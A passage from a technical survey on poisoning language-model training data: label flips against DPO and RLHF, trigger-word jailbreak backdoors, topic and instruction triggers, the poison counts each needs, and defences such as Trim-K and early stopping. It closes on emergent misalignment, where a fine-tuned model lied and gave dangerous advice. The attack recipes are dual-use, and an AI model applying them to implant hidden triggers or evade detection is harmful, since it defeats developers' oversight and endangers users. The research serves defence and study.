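If g† has length 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 20 / 0.2 = 100 flips. An attacker who accepts an approximate result, with a leftover gradient of length 5, needs at least 75.

To reach the bound, all 100 pairs would need the largest possible feature difference and would have to point in exactly the right direction. If the flips were at right angles to one another, their combined length would grow only with the square root of their number, and cancelling the same gradient would take 10,000 of them. There may also be no set of flips that works. Yang and colleagues note that checking whether one exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

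Since g† is a sum over all the pairs, doubling the dataset with similar pairs roughly doubles the minimum number of flips. The bound therefore acts more like a minimum poisoning rate than a minimum poison count. A small β protects the model less than the formula seems to imply. It reduces the effect of each flip, but it also shrinks g†, because every clean pair's gradient contains the same factor β, and the two effects mostly cancel.

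In a second paper, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) tried to reverse what DPO had learned from three public datasets by flipping labels, using 6,000 pairs from each dataset. Flipping 5% of the labels left 67% to 70% of the target gradient uncancelled, and flipping 30% left 10% to 17%. A less ambitious goal than reversing everything the model learned should take fewer flips.

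### What the log-linear assumption leaves out

A real language model learns its features, and they change during fine-tuning. A flip still shifts the gradient by exactly β times the difference between the gradients of ln π_θ(y_w|x) and ln π_θ(y_l|x), but this shift now depends on θ. An attacker can calculate it at the weights they are aiming for, but not throughout training.

With the small penalty that Yang and colleagues add on large weight changes, a log-linear model's loss has a single minimum, so if the flips make the gradient zero at θ†, training will end there. A neural network's loss can have many points where the gradient is zero, so training may stop at a different one. The cap of 2β per flip also depends on the fixed features, so the lower bound doesn't carry over to a language model.

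For RLHF, a similar identity holds during reward model training if the reward is a linear function of fixed features. The theory doesn't cover the reinforcement learning step that follows.

The attack experiments in the first paper were also easier than a real attack. In one, Yang and colleagues picked seven pairs out of 50, calculated the gradient shift that flipping them would produce, and made that shift the target, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. Their methods found the same seven pairs, which shows that the search works but not that an attacker could reach a useful target. The experiment had no trigger, either. θ† could in principle describe a model with a backdoor, but the attacker would need existing pairs whose flips together produced that backdoor.

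### Adding a trigger to the prompt

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes an attack that alters the prompts in preference data as well as flipping the choices. A malicious annotator writes a harmful request, adds a secret word at the end, and marks the more harmful of two responses as the better one. The aim is to train a model that obeys any harmful request containing the secret word but otherwise behaves safely.

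They simulated this on about 42,500 harmlessness comparisons that Anthropic had published, adding the trigger to some prompts and swapping the choices. They then used RLHF to train the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer response higher.

| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
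|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 comparisons, the reward model's accuracy falls below 50% when the trigger is present. A complete reversal would lower the smaller model's accuracy to about 27%, because it gets about 27% of pairs wrong without poisoning. Poisoning 0.5% of the data takes it roughly two thirds of the way there, and 5% takes it nearly all the way. The smaller model's accuracy without the trigger doesn't fall, so a routine test would not reveal the problem. Six other triggers, including a single character, worked about as well.

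The language model was much harder to backdoor than the reward model. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO with the poisoned reward models, then collected responses to 224 test prompts with and without the trigger. A clean reward model scored the responses for harmfulness, with the trigger removed from its input. In both sizes of language model, the backdoor appeared only when 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100) were poisoned, ten times the rate that had corrupted the reward model.

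This gap is why Rando and Tramèr call RLHF "surprisingly robust". In ordinary fine-tuning on written answers, an attacker can supply the harmful text. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and the attacker can neither choose nor label them. If the model rarely writes anything harmful, the corrupted reward model rarely has harmful text to reward. More poisoning helps the attacker partly by putting more triggered prompts into this stage. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF may resist poisoning because it already has to handle frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

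The attack can work below the 5% threshold. At 3% poisoning, it worked after two passes of PPO instead of one, though less well than at 5%. It also worked at 3% when the attacker poisoned only conversations about murder, but that backdoor carried over poorly to other kinds of harm.

When the poisoning did produce a backdoor, reinforcement learning extended it to topics that were not in the poisoned data. The backdoor did not extend to new prompts when Rando and Tramèr trained a model on the same data with supervised fine-tuning alone.

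Their setup favoured the attacker in some respects. The same prompts appeared in both stages of training, so the triggered prompts carried over into PPO, and nobody checked the labels. If a developer used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger might never appear in that stage. But they were limited to prompts and responses from an old dataset, while a real annotator could write prompts to suit the model under attack.

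The harmlessness score also didn't reflect a problem that a user would notice quickly. On the harmful prompts for which Rando and Tramèr print sample answers, both models with 10% poisoning replied with only three dots when there was no trigger, and a reward model for harmlessness gives that reply a good score.

### Is DPO easier to poison?

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues ran the same kind of attack on DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025, first released in 2024). They used the same Anthropic dataset and three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Google's Gemma). Their main finding is that poisoning 0.5% of the pairs can be enough for the attack to work, compared with 4% to 5% for PPO.

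The lower rate applies only when the attacker chooses the pairs carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues did this by training a copy of the model on the clean data and using it to find the pairs with the most influence on training. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO also needed 4% to 5%. The rates from both studies are approximate because harmfulness rises gradually, with no clear threshold at which an attack starts to work.

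| Training | Trigger in the prompt | Choice of pairs | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Random | 5% |
| PPO | Yes | One harmful topic | 3% |
| DPO | Yes | Random | 4–5% |
| DPO | Yes | Most influential | 0.5% |
| DPO | No | Most influential | 25% |

The 0.5% result also took several passes through the data. After five passes, GPT-4 rated the poisoned Llama 2's triggered responses at 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness, almost the same as the 3.43 from 4% random poisoning. After two passes, the rating was only 2.09, compared with 1.99 for random poisoning at the same 0.5% rate. On Mistral, the effect at 0.5% was still modest after five passes but strong at 1%.

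An ordinary annotator could not choose pairs this way, because it requires access to the whole dataset and the target model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, so an attacker might sometimes be able to use a similar model instead. A data vendor or the author of a public dataset is best placed to do this, if they can guess which open model their customers will fine-tune.

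Carefully choosing which pairs to poison didn't help much against RLHF. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the pairs with the clearest difference in harmfulness, the reward model was about as corrupted as with random pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF weaken a carefully chosen attack. But the two studies ranked pairs differently, and a better ranking might work against PPO too.

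Without a trigger, flipping labels was far less efficient. On Mistral, flipping the most influential 25% of pairs had about the same effect as flipping a random 50%. This fits the log-linear experiments, in which a 5% budget left most of the target gradient in place. The likely reason is that flipped labels without a trigger contradict the correct labels on similar prompts. A trigger avoids most of this conflict because few or no correctly labeled pairs contain it, just as no clean review contained the rare word in the film-review example.

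Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower β made DPO more vulnerable. A lower β lets the model move further from the reference model, so a developer who lowers it to increase the influence of good labels also increases the influence of bad ones.

### Flipping labels on one topic

All the models in these two studies are from 2023 or early 2024, and none has more than 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr found no difference between models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, but that range is too narrow to conclude much about current models. PoisonBench, a benchmark by Fu and colleagues, compares how vulnerable different language models are to poisoned preference data.

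Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, tested an attack that flips choices without changing the prompts. Their attacker runs, or has tampered with, the software a developer uses for preference training. The software uses a classifier to find pairs containing hate speech and swaps the choices in some or all of them. The topic then works as a natural trigger, as the combinations of objects did in image data.

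Entezami and Naseh trained two small reward models, one based on DistilBERT and the other on the smallest GPT-2. Flipping the choice in every pair on the target topic lowered the DistilBERT model's accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and the GPT-2 model's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Flipping a quarter of the pairs lowered accuracy by about 2 points and 1 point, respectively. A developer could easily attribute such a small drop to noisy labels, especially since reward models get many pairs wrong anyway. Entezami and Naseh report that language models trained with the corrupted reward models misbehaved on the target topic. These reward models are tiny by current standards, so the result shows that the attack is possible but gives little idea of how many flips it would take against a modern system.

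### A defence that doesn't look for the flips

One response is to find and delete the corrupted pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several standard filters on their poisoned DPO data, and most failed. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing those with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the poisoned pairs when they had been carefully selected, but did poorly when they had been selected at random.

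The second paper by Yang, Xu and Lai, from October 2026, takes another approach. In the log-linear model, flipping a pair shifts the gradient by βv, so the length of that vector measures how much damage the flip could do. Call it the pair's impact score:

s = β ‖v‖

Swapping the winner and loser turns v into −v, which has the same length. The defender can therefore calculate every score correctly even if someone has already flipped some of the choices in the data.

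Trim-K ranks the pairs by score, drops the K highest, and runs ordinary DPO on the rest. K is the defender's upper limit on the number of flips. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K lower weights. The pair at rank j gets the weight e^(−(K+1−j)/τ), so the highest-scoring pair counts least, and τ controls how quickly the weights rise toward 1 as j increases. Neither method involves guessing which labels are wrong.

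Yang and colleagues prove a guarantee that covers every possible choice of up to K flips, including one by an attacker who knows about the defence. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the next score after those. At any weights in the region where training takes place, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the gradient of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

(Kδ + S) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

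The first part of the bound limits the harm from discarding good pairs, and the second limits the harm from flips among the pairs that remain. Soft-Trim-K has a similar proven bound. A further theorem divides the limit on the gradient by the minimum curvature of the loss to get a limit on how far the final weights can move. This theorem holds only for log-linear models whose weights stay within a bounded region during training, and the curvature may be very small, which would make the limit loose.

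Suppose there are N = 10,000 pairs and K is 100. The top 100 scores average 0.15, so their sum S is 15, and the next score is 0.12. The two parts of the bound are then 0.0027 and 0.0012, which total 0.0039. With no defence, 100 flips can shift the average gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.0015. The bound for Trim-K is always larger because it adds to S/N. So it limits the damage but doesn't show that trimming is better than no defence. Trimming can still be better in practice, because dropping good pairs usually does less harm than the worst case allows.

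### How well trimming worked

Yang and colleagues ran their main experiment on 160,000 training pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which comes from Reddit. The model was log-linear, with features from a small, frozen text encoder. The attacker flipped 30% of the labels, a rate Yang and colleagues describe as a severe stress test. None of the attacks used a trigger, so the results concern the model's general behaviour and can't show whether trimming removes a backdoor.

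The table gives the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean data, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt. Zero means the two models behave identically on those responses. In the "penalty" rows, training includes an added term that penalizes moving the weights away from those of the reference model.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Targeted flips |
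|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| Correction for random noise | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes. The remaining gap of 0.018 comes from losing 48,000 pairs. Yang and colleagues found the same gap when they trimmed that many pairs from clean data, where the gap for Soft-Trim-K was only 0.007. If the defender knows there is no attack and sets K to zero, both methods reduce to ordinary DPO and there is no gap.

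Trimming alone worsened the outcome against the targeted attack, which tried to reverse what the model had learned. Trim-K dropped only 42% of the flipped pairs. This lowered the share of wrong labels from 30% to about 25%, but Trim-K also removed nearly 28,000 correctly labelled pairs with high scores. The penalty alone cut the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118.

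WDPO, an existing method for coping with shifts in the data, did better still at 0.103. Its results hardly change from column to column, and it scored 0.096 with no attack. In this experiment it acts as a strong penalty on moving away from the reference model, so labels of every kind have less effect. The correction for random noise was easily the best method against random flips but the worst against targeted ones, so a developer who has tested a defence only on random label noise can't assume it will stop an attacker.

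In the experiments with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, when the attacker flipped 5% of the labels, every version with the penalty ended up further from the clean model than undefended DPO did. On the Stanford data, the divergence was 0.015 without a defence and 0.030 for Trim-K with the penalty. When the attacker flipped 30%, the divergence was 0.110 without a defence and 0.039 for Trim-K with the penalty. The defence therefore helped only against attacks much larger than most developers would expect.

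Choosing K is also hard, because the guarantee fails if K is too low and a high value discards good data. Yang and colleagues tried picking K using a model trained on clean data, which a real defender wouldn't have. Although 20% of the labels were flipped, the best setting for Trim-K without the penalty was to trim nothing in eight of nine runs.

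## Poisoned examples in fine-tuning data and how many it takes

An attacker who writes whole examples for instruction tuning can put a trigger in the request and the unwanted behaviour in the answer, which an attacker who can only swap preference choices cannot do. The main question is then how many of these examples the attacker has to get into the data.

### The parts of a poisoned set

Souly and colleagues wanted a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger phrase follows them. They built their fine-tuning data from three parts:

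| Part | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | Harmful, with the trigger | Complies |
| Paired examples | Harmful, without the trigger | Refuses |
| Ordinary data | Harmless | Helps as usual |

They drew the first two parts from the same pool of harmful questions and always used equal numbers of each.

The paired examples make the behaviour conditional. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request with probability σ(s), where s = a + b when the trigger is present and s = a when it isn't. Here a is the weight on the features harmful requests share, and b is the weight on the trigger. A model with safety training might start with a = −3 and b = 0, so it complies about 5% of the time.

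If the attacker adds only the poisoned examples, each one raises the weights a and b by the same amount, because each contains both features. Each weight has to rise by 3 to take the triggered score from −3 to +3. The score without the trigger is then 0, so the model also complies with half of all harmful requests that have no trigger, which a developer would notice quickly.

The paired refusals contain harmful requests but no trigger, so they lower a and don't change b. With equal numbers of both kinds of example, training can reach a = −3 and b = 6, where the model complies 95% of the time with the trigger and 5% of the time without it. The poisoned examples then push a up with a force of 1 − σ(3), or 0.05, and the refusals push it down with an equal force, σ(−3), while further training widens the gap between the two compliance rates.

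In the film-review example, the 4,900 clean negative reviews served the same purpose. An attacker may not need to supply paired examples, because a developer's own safety data probably contains many refusals.

The ordinary data is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Souly and colleagues checked this on one model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned. It answered 75% of a set of easy science questions correctly, down from 95% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without any poison did worse, scoring 50%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to the training data, which contained no multiple-choice questions and so made the models worse at replying with a letter.

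### Wrong labels and correct labels

The attacker can give poisoned examples wrong labels, or use clean-label poison, whose labels look correct even to a careful annotator. Wan, Wallace and colleagues tried both on T5, a pretrained language model from Google, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). They fine-tuned it on ten sentiment and toxicity datasets, with about 500 examples from each, and put poisoned examples in five of them. The trigger was the name of a film character. The attack was meant to make the model classify any text containing the name as positive in sentiment tasks and as harmless in toxicity tasks.

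They tested the model on 13 other datasets, using negative texts into which they had inserted the name. With 100 wrong-label examples, about 2% of the training set, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of these texts. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400, still lower than with 100 wrong-label examples. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall.

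A simple classifier shows where the difference comes from. Wan and colleagues calculate how strongly one example labelled "positive" pushes up the trigger's weight:

push = c / (1 + e^s)

Here c is the number of times the trigger appears in the text, and s is the classifier's current score for the text. A negative review with s = −3 and a false "positive" label gives a push of 0.95 for each appearance of the trigger. A truly positive review with s = +3 gives only 0.05, because the classifier already gives the positive label a high probability. The best clean-label examples are therefore barely positive texts, with s close to 0 and a push of about 0.5. Wan and colleagues searched for such texts that also repeated the trigger, and someone inspecting the data could look for the same signs.

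The 92.8% figure is a rough estimate. In a separate comparison, again with 100 wrong-label examples, the same method reached 69.2% on the sentiment tasks and 70.7% on the toxicity tasks. Randomly chosen examples did better on sentiment (83.8%) but much worse on toxicity (37.7%). Results also varied between training runs.

### Instructions and topics as triggers

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Instructions as Backdoors*, used the task instruction as the trigger. Many fine-tuning examples consist of an instruction, a text and a label. The attacker takes some examples that already have the desired label and rewrites only the instruction. The model learns to give that label whenever it sees the new wording, whatever text follows. On four classification datasets, the best version succeeded 95.4% of the time on average against FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had instruction-tuned. The best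 of five attacks that altered the text succeeded 46.0% of the time. The poisoning rate could be as low as 1%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Some of the successes are probably mistakes the model would have made anyway, since three quite different weak triggers all scored about 35% on the hate-speech data. An inspector would find no wrong labels, but might notice an unusual instruction that always comes with the same label.

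When the trigger is a topic, the attacker doesn't need to add anything to the finished model's input, because ordinary users will ask about the topic anyway. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) made a model answer as though the user had added a hidden instruction, such as one to be subtly negative. The poisoned examples pair normal questions about the topic with slanted answers and never mention the instruction. The researchers replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a public instruction-tuning dataset, and fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama on the result. Negative answers rose from 0% to 44.5% for a US politician, from 6% to 72% for an AI company, and from 10% to 32% for abortion. The researchers suspect that abortion was hardest because the pretraining data contained so much discussion of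 it. The attack was also well targeted, since negative answers rose by only 1.5 percentage points for the most similar of nine topics compared with the politician.

Yan and colleagues found that far fewer examples could have a large effect. With 26 poisoned examples, or 0.05% of the data, 26% of the answers about the politician were negative. With 52, 40% of them were, close to the 44.5% they got with ten times as many. But they kept the dataset the same size throughout, so these results can't show whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters.

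### A hundred times more clean data

Separating the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data requires holding that number fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues did this in October 2025 with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that already refuses most harmful requests. They generated about 2,000 harmful questions, kept only those the model refused, and removed training questions too similar to the test questions. They then varied the number of poisoned examples and increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They trained each model for one pass through the data, in random order.

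GPT-4o judged whether each response complied with the request. For each setting, Souly and colleagues reported the median attack success rate, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy across five runs.

For a given number of poisoned examples, attack success was almost the same with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. The model whose science scores appear above complied with 96% of harmful requests when they included the trigger. It refused all of them without the trigger, and 93% when a similar phrase replaced it.

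Suppose the poison count is 100. The poisoning rates for the smallest and largest sets are

100 / (1,000 + 100) = 9.1%

100 / (100,000 + 100) = 0.1%

(Souly and colleagues sometimes describe the 1,000 as the total size, which would make the first rate 10%.) If success depended only on the rate, an attacker would need 10,000 poisoned examples in the larger set to match the effect of 100 in the smaller one.

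They also ran experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers upload data, though OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method. One experiment trained the model to answer in German instead of English when it saw the trigger. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Most results for the largest dataset come from a single run because training on it was expensive. A second experiment, on harmful requests, showed the same pattern, although GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama.

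The amount of clean data does have a small effect. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the dataset size and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, 80% attack success takes about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The required number grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

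The formula is only a rough guide to the trend, and Souly and colleagues warn that many others would fit about as well. Fitted to the German experiment, it predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but they needed 50 to 90.

### Why clean data dilutes the poison so little

In the film-review classifier, an extra 99,000 clean reviews without the rare word would have no effect on that word's weight.

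Suppose that training makes a single pass and that each poisoned review raises the weight w by η(1 − p), where η is the learning rate and p is the probability the classifier currently gives to "positive". A typical negative review scores w − 3 once the rare word is in it. Adding up the steps over k poisoned reviews gives, approximately,

w + e^(w−3) = ηk + 0.05

If η is 0.26, the first 15 poisoned reviews raise w to about 3, which gives triggered negative reviews an even chance of being classified as positive. It takes 100 poisoned reviews in total to raise w to 6 and the probability to 95%. The equation doesn't include the number of clean reviews.

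Poisoning works only if the trigger is distinctive enough for the model to treat it as a separate feature. When Xu and colleagues replaced one word of an instruction with a synonym, the attack succeeded 12.4% of the time on average, compared with 95.4% when they rewrote the whole instruction. They suggest that the synonym left the poisoned instruction too similar to the original.

A language model also differs from this classifier because the parameters that detect the trigger are used for other tasks too, so clean training could interfere with the backdoor. The Llama results suggest that it interferes only a little when poisoned and clean examples are presented in random order.

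The number of training steps on poisoned data may also matter. When Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of another model, Pythia, with poisoned data, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch (the group of examples used for one parameter update) contained more of them. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they have not tested this directly, and they saw the effect only when batches contained many poisoned examples.

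If they are right, a larger dataset could help the attacker a little. The Llama runs used batches of 32. In a set of 1,000 examples, 100 poisoned ones are spread over about 31 steps, roughly three to a step. In a set of 100,000, they are spread over nearly 100 of the 3,125 steps. About three times as many steps then include poison, which might offset part of the interference from the clean data.

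### Learning rate and order

The developer's training choices can matter more than the size of the dataset. In the German experiment, reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. The film-review equation correctly predicts an increase but overestimates it, because the equation contains only the product ηk and so implies sixteen times as many examples. In the Llama runs, the attack also needed more poison at lower learning rates.

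The order of the fine-tuning examples also matters. Souly and colleagues compared mixing the poisoned examples in at random with putting them all at the beginning or all at the end. Random order worked best for the attacker. Poison at the beginning mostly failed because the clean training that followed wore the backdoor away, so the amount of clean data becomes important again in this case.

Poisoned examples placed at the end of training worked when there were about 100 or more, but not when there were 20. When Souly and colleagues reduced the whole dataset from 10,000 examples to 1,000, fewer poisoned examples were enough at the end, so clean training beforehand seems to make a backdoor harder to learn. They can't explain why. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore nearly independent of the amount of clean data only when the two are mixed together.

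Gradually lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning, as many developers do, made little difference when the poisoned examples were in random order. Poisoned examples at the end no longer worked, because the model was hardly changing by then. Random order is the most realistic case, since developers usually shuffle their data, and it also suits the attacker best.

### Learning the task before the trigger

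Pretrained language models tend to learn the ordinary task first and the backdoor later. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned Meta's RoBERTa model on poisoned text-classification data and found that task accuracy rose first and attack success caught up later. In the model's feature space, negative reviews with a trigger lay among the other negative reviews early in training, but by the end they had formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

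A model can learn its task before it learns a trigger, even if the trigger is easy to learn. Each pass through the data includes thousands of clean examples that teach the task and far fewer examples that teach the trigger. Pretraining has already given the model useful features for the task.

Zhu and colleagues call the first stage "moderate fitting", and their defence is to keep the model from going past it. A developer can do this by training for fewer passes, lowering the learning rate, or restricting how freely the parameters can change. For the third method, they generated all of an adapter's parameters from a very short list of numbers. On film reviews with rare words as triggers, shortening that list from 32 numbers to 4 reduced attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy on clean reviews fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

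The defence is much weaker against triggers that change more of the text. After Zhu and colleagues applied it, attacks still succeeded about 42% of the time when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, an added sentence or a biblical writing style. For the sentence-structure trigger, attack success rose from 42% to 66% when the poisoning rate went from 10% to 20%. The dataset stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned examples doubled too, and the result doesn't show whether the rate or the number made the difference.

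Wan and colleagues found the same order of learning in T5. Stopping training after two passes through the data instead of ten reduced attack success from 92.8% to 21.4%, but accuracy on the ordinary tasks was 4.5% lower. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced attack success to 29.9% and accuracy by 8.0%. A developer who doesn't know whether the data is poisoned may not want to accept that loss of accuracy.

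The order of learning also affects when a developer should look for poison. Wan and colleagues ranked training examples by loss, since a model that has learned the task but not the trigger has a high loss on wrong-label poison. Removing half of the poison required deleting the 22.4% of examples with the highest loss before any fine-tuning, 6.3% after two passes, and 53.2% after six passes, because by then the model had learned the poisoned examples too.

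Stopping training early may not help much with newer models. Souly and colleagues trained Llama models on each poisoned example only once, and the models still learned the backdoor.

Whether an image model learns clean or poisoned examples faster seems to depend on pretraining. Earlier work found that networks trained from scratch fit poisoned examples faster. Zhu and colleagues found that a network pretrained on ImageNet fit clean examples faster, at least when the trigger was a small patch and the learning rate was low. Neither fewer passes over the data nor a lower learning rate worked against a trigger pattern blended over the whole picture.

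### Where the constant count breaks down

The evidence that fine-tuning attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples comes from two models, two fairly simple behaviours and triggers that don't occur in the clean data. Other experiments show the effect of changing some of these conditions.

Clean examples that contain the trigger make a large difference. Yan and colleagues kept 260 poisoned examples in the Alpaca data and added clean examples on the same subject. They did this for the attack that produced negative answers about the politician and for a second attack that made the model insert a fixed line of code into Python programs.

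| Clean examples on the subject | Negative answers about the politician | Python answers with the inserted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 130 | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 260 | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 390 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 520 | 13.0% | 1.2% |

(The counts are approximate, and the original data already had seven examples that mentioned the politician.) The poison count was the same in every row, yet the effect fell by more than two thirds in one case and almost disappeared in the other. This matches the arithmetic, because clean examples that contain the trigger reduce its weight. Souly and colleagues multiplied their clean data by a hundred, but none of it contained their trigger. It is therefore most plausible that a constant number of poisoned examples is enough when the trigger is a secret phrase, and least plausible when it is a common topic. Developers can defend common subjects such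 as Python by adding clean examples about them, but, as Yan and colleagues point out, they can't cover every controversial topic in advance.

Harder behaviours take more examples. In the same dataset, 26 poisoned examples were enough to shift opinions about the politician, but the code attack began to work only at about 260. Yan and colleagues suggest that the inserted line was harder to learn because it could appear anywhere in a program and was unrelated to the request. A few hundred examples may not be enough to teach a long sequence of actions, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

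The strength of an attack can also depend on how many training tasks the poisoned examples are spread across. In a second set of experiments, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task, such as translation or summarising, when the trigger appeared. They used 756 poisoned examples each time but divided them among different numbers of tasks. When they poisoned only two tasks, the trigger lowered the average score on new tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1-point drop in a clean model. With 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points depending on the training run, and with 36 it was between 42.9 and 46.0.

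Souly and colleagues also added a paired refusal with every poisoned example, so the two counts rose together. A set with 100 poisoned examples had 100 refusals that helped make the backdoor precise. An attacker who can insert only poisoned examples depends on the developer's data for the refusals.

### Adapters

Many developers now train an adapter instead of the whole model, usually with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), and the same poisoned data seems to have less effect when they do. With 520 poisoned examples, Yan and colleagues got 44.5% negative answers about the politician when they trained the whole 7-billion-parameter model and 33.0% when they trained a LoRA adapter. The figures were 72.0% and 61.0% for the AI company, and 32.0% and 16.0% for abortion. A clean model with an adapter already gave 12.5% negative answers about abortion, so the attack added only 3.5 percentage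 points there.

That is still weak protection. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA did not defend RoBERTa well, and that their own defence needed a much tighter restriction. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) showed that poisoned training data can reliably implant backdoors in adapters. It also examines the lowest poisoning rate that works and how much the results vary between training runs. Virtual prompt injection is still used as a test case for adapters, and is one of five attacks included in *LoRA-Patch* (2026), which proposes a defence for models with backdoored adapters.

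### Larger and newer models

Larger models often learn more from the same number of poisoned examples. When Yan and colleagues trained adapters on models from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, negative answers about the politician rose from 33.0% to 40.5%, and those about abortion rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment and toxicity experiments, the 3-billion-parameter T5 misclassified more than twice as many triggered texts as the 770-million-parameter version.

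But there are many exceptions. The code attack was less effective on a 13-billion-parameter model than on a 7-billion-parameter one. The attempt to make T5 fail at every task lowered the smallest model's performance by 36.9 points, but lowered that of the largest, 11-billion-parameter model by only 25.0. Yan and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at ignoring training examples that look like noise, such as those containing an irrelevant line of code.

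How easily a model can be poisoned depends on its earlier training as well as its size. Xu and colleagues attacked two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one straight from pretraining and one that Meta had also trained as a chatbot with human feedback. On film reviews, the attack worked 96.5% of the time on the pretrained model and 76.3% of the time on the chatbot. On hate speech, the rates were 83.3% and 45.6%. They think the safety training made the chatbot harder to poison, and the larger drop on hate speech fits that explanation.

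Tests from 2026 also show no simple trend. Li and colleagues compared several attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One attack, a backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another, had worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier research but failed completely on models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters. In the ToxScreen experiments, implanting backdoors also worked better in some models than in others.

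The two models used for the fine-tuning result are now old, and OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-3.5-turbo. The best evidence that larger models don't need more poisoned examples comes from pretraining, where Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

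## Implanted behaviour that no single example shows

The poisoned examples described so far all contain something a careful reader could find, such as a wrong label, an odd phrase or a slanted answer. But a model generalises from its whole training set, so fine-tuning can also give it a behaviour that no single example shows.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Someone reading the dataset could find the insecure code but no examples of the other behaviour.

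The rate depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% came from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

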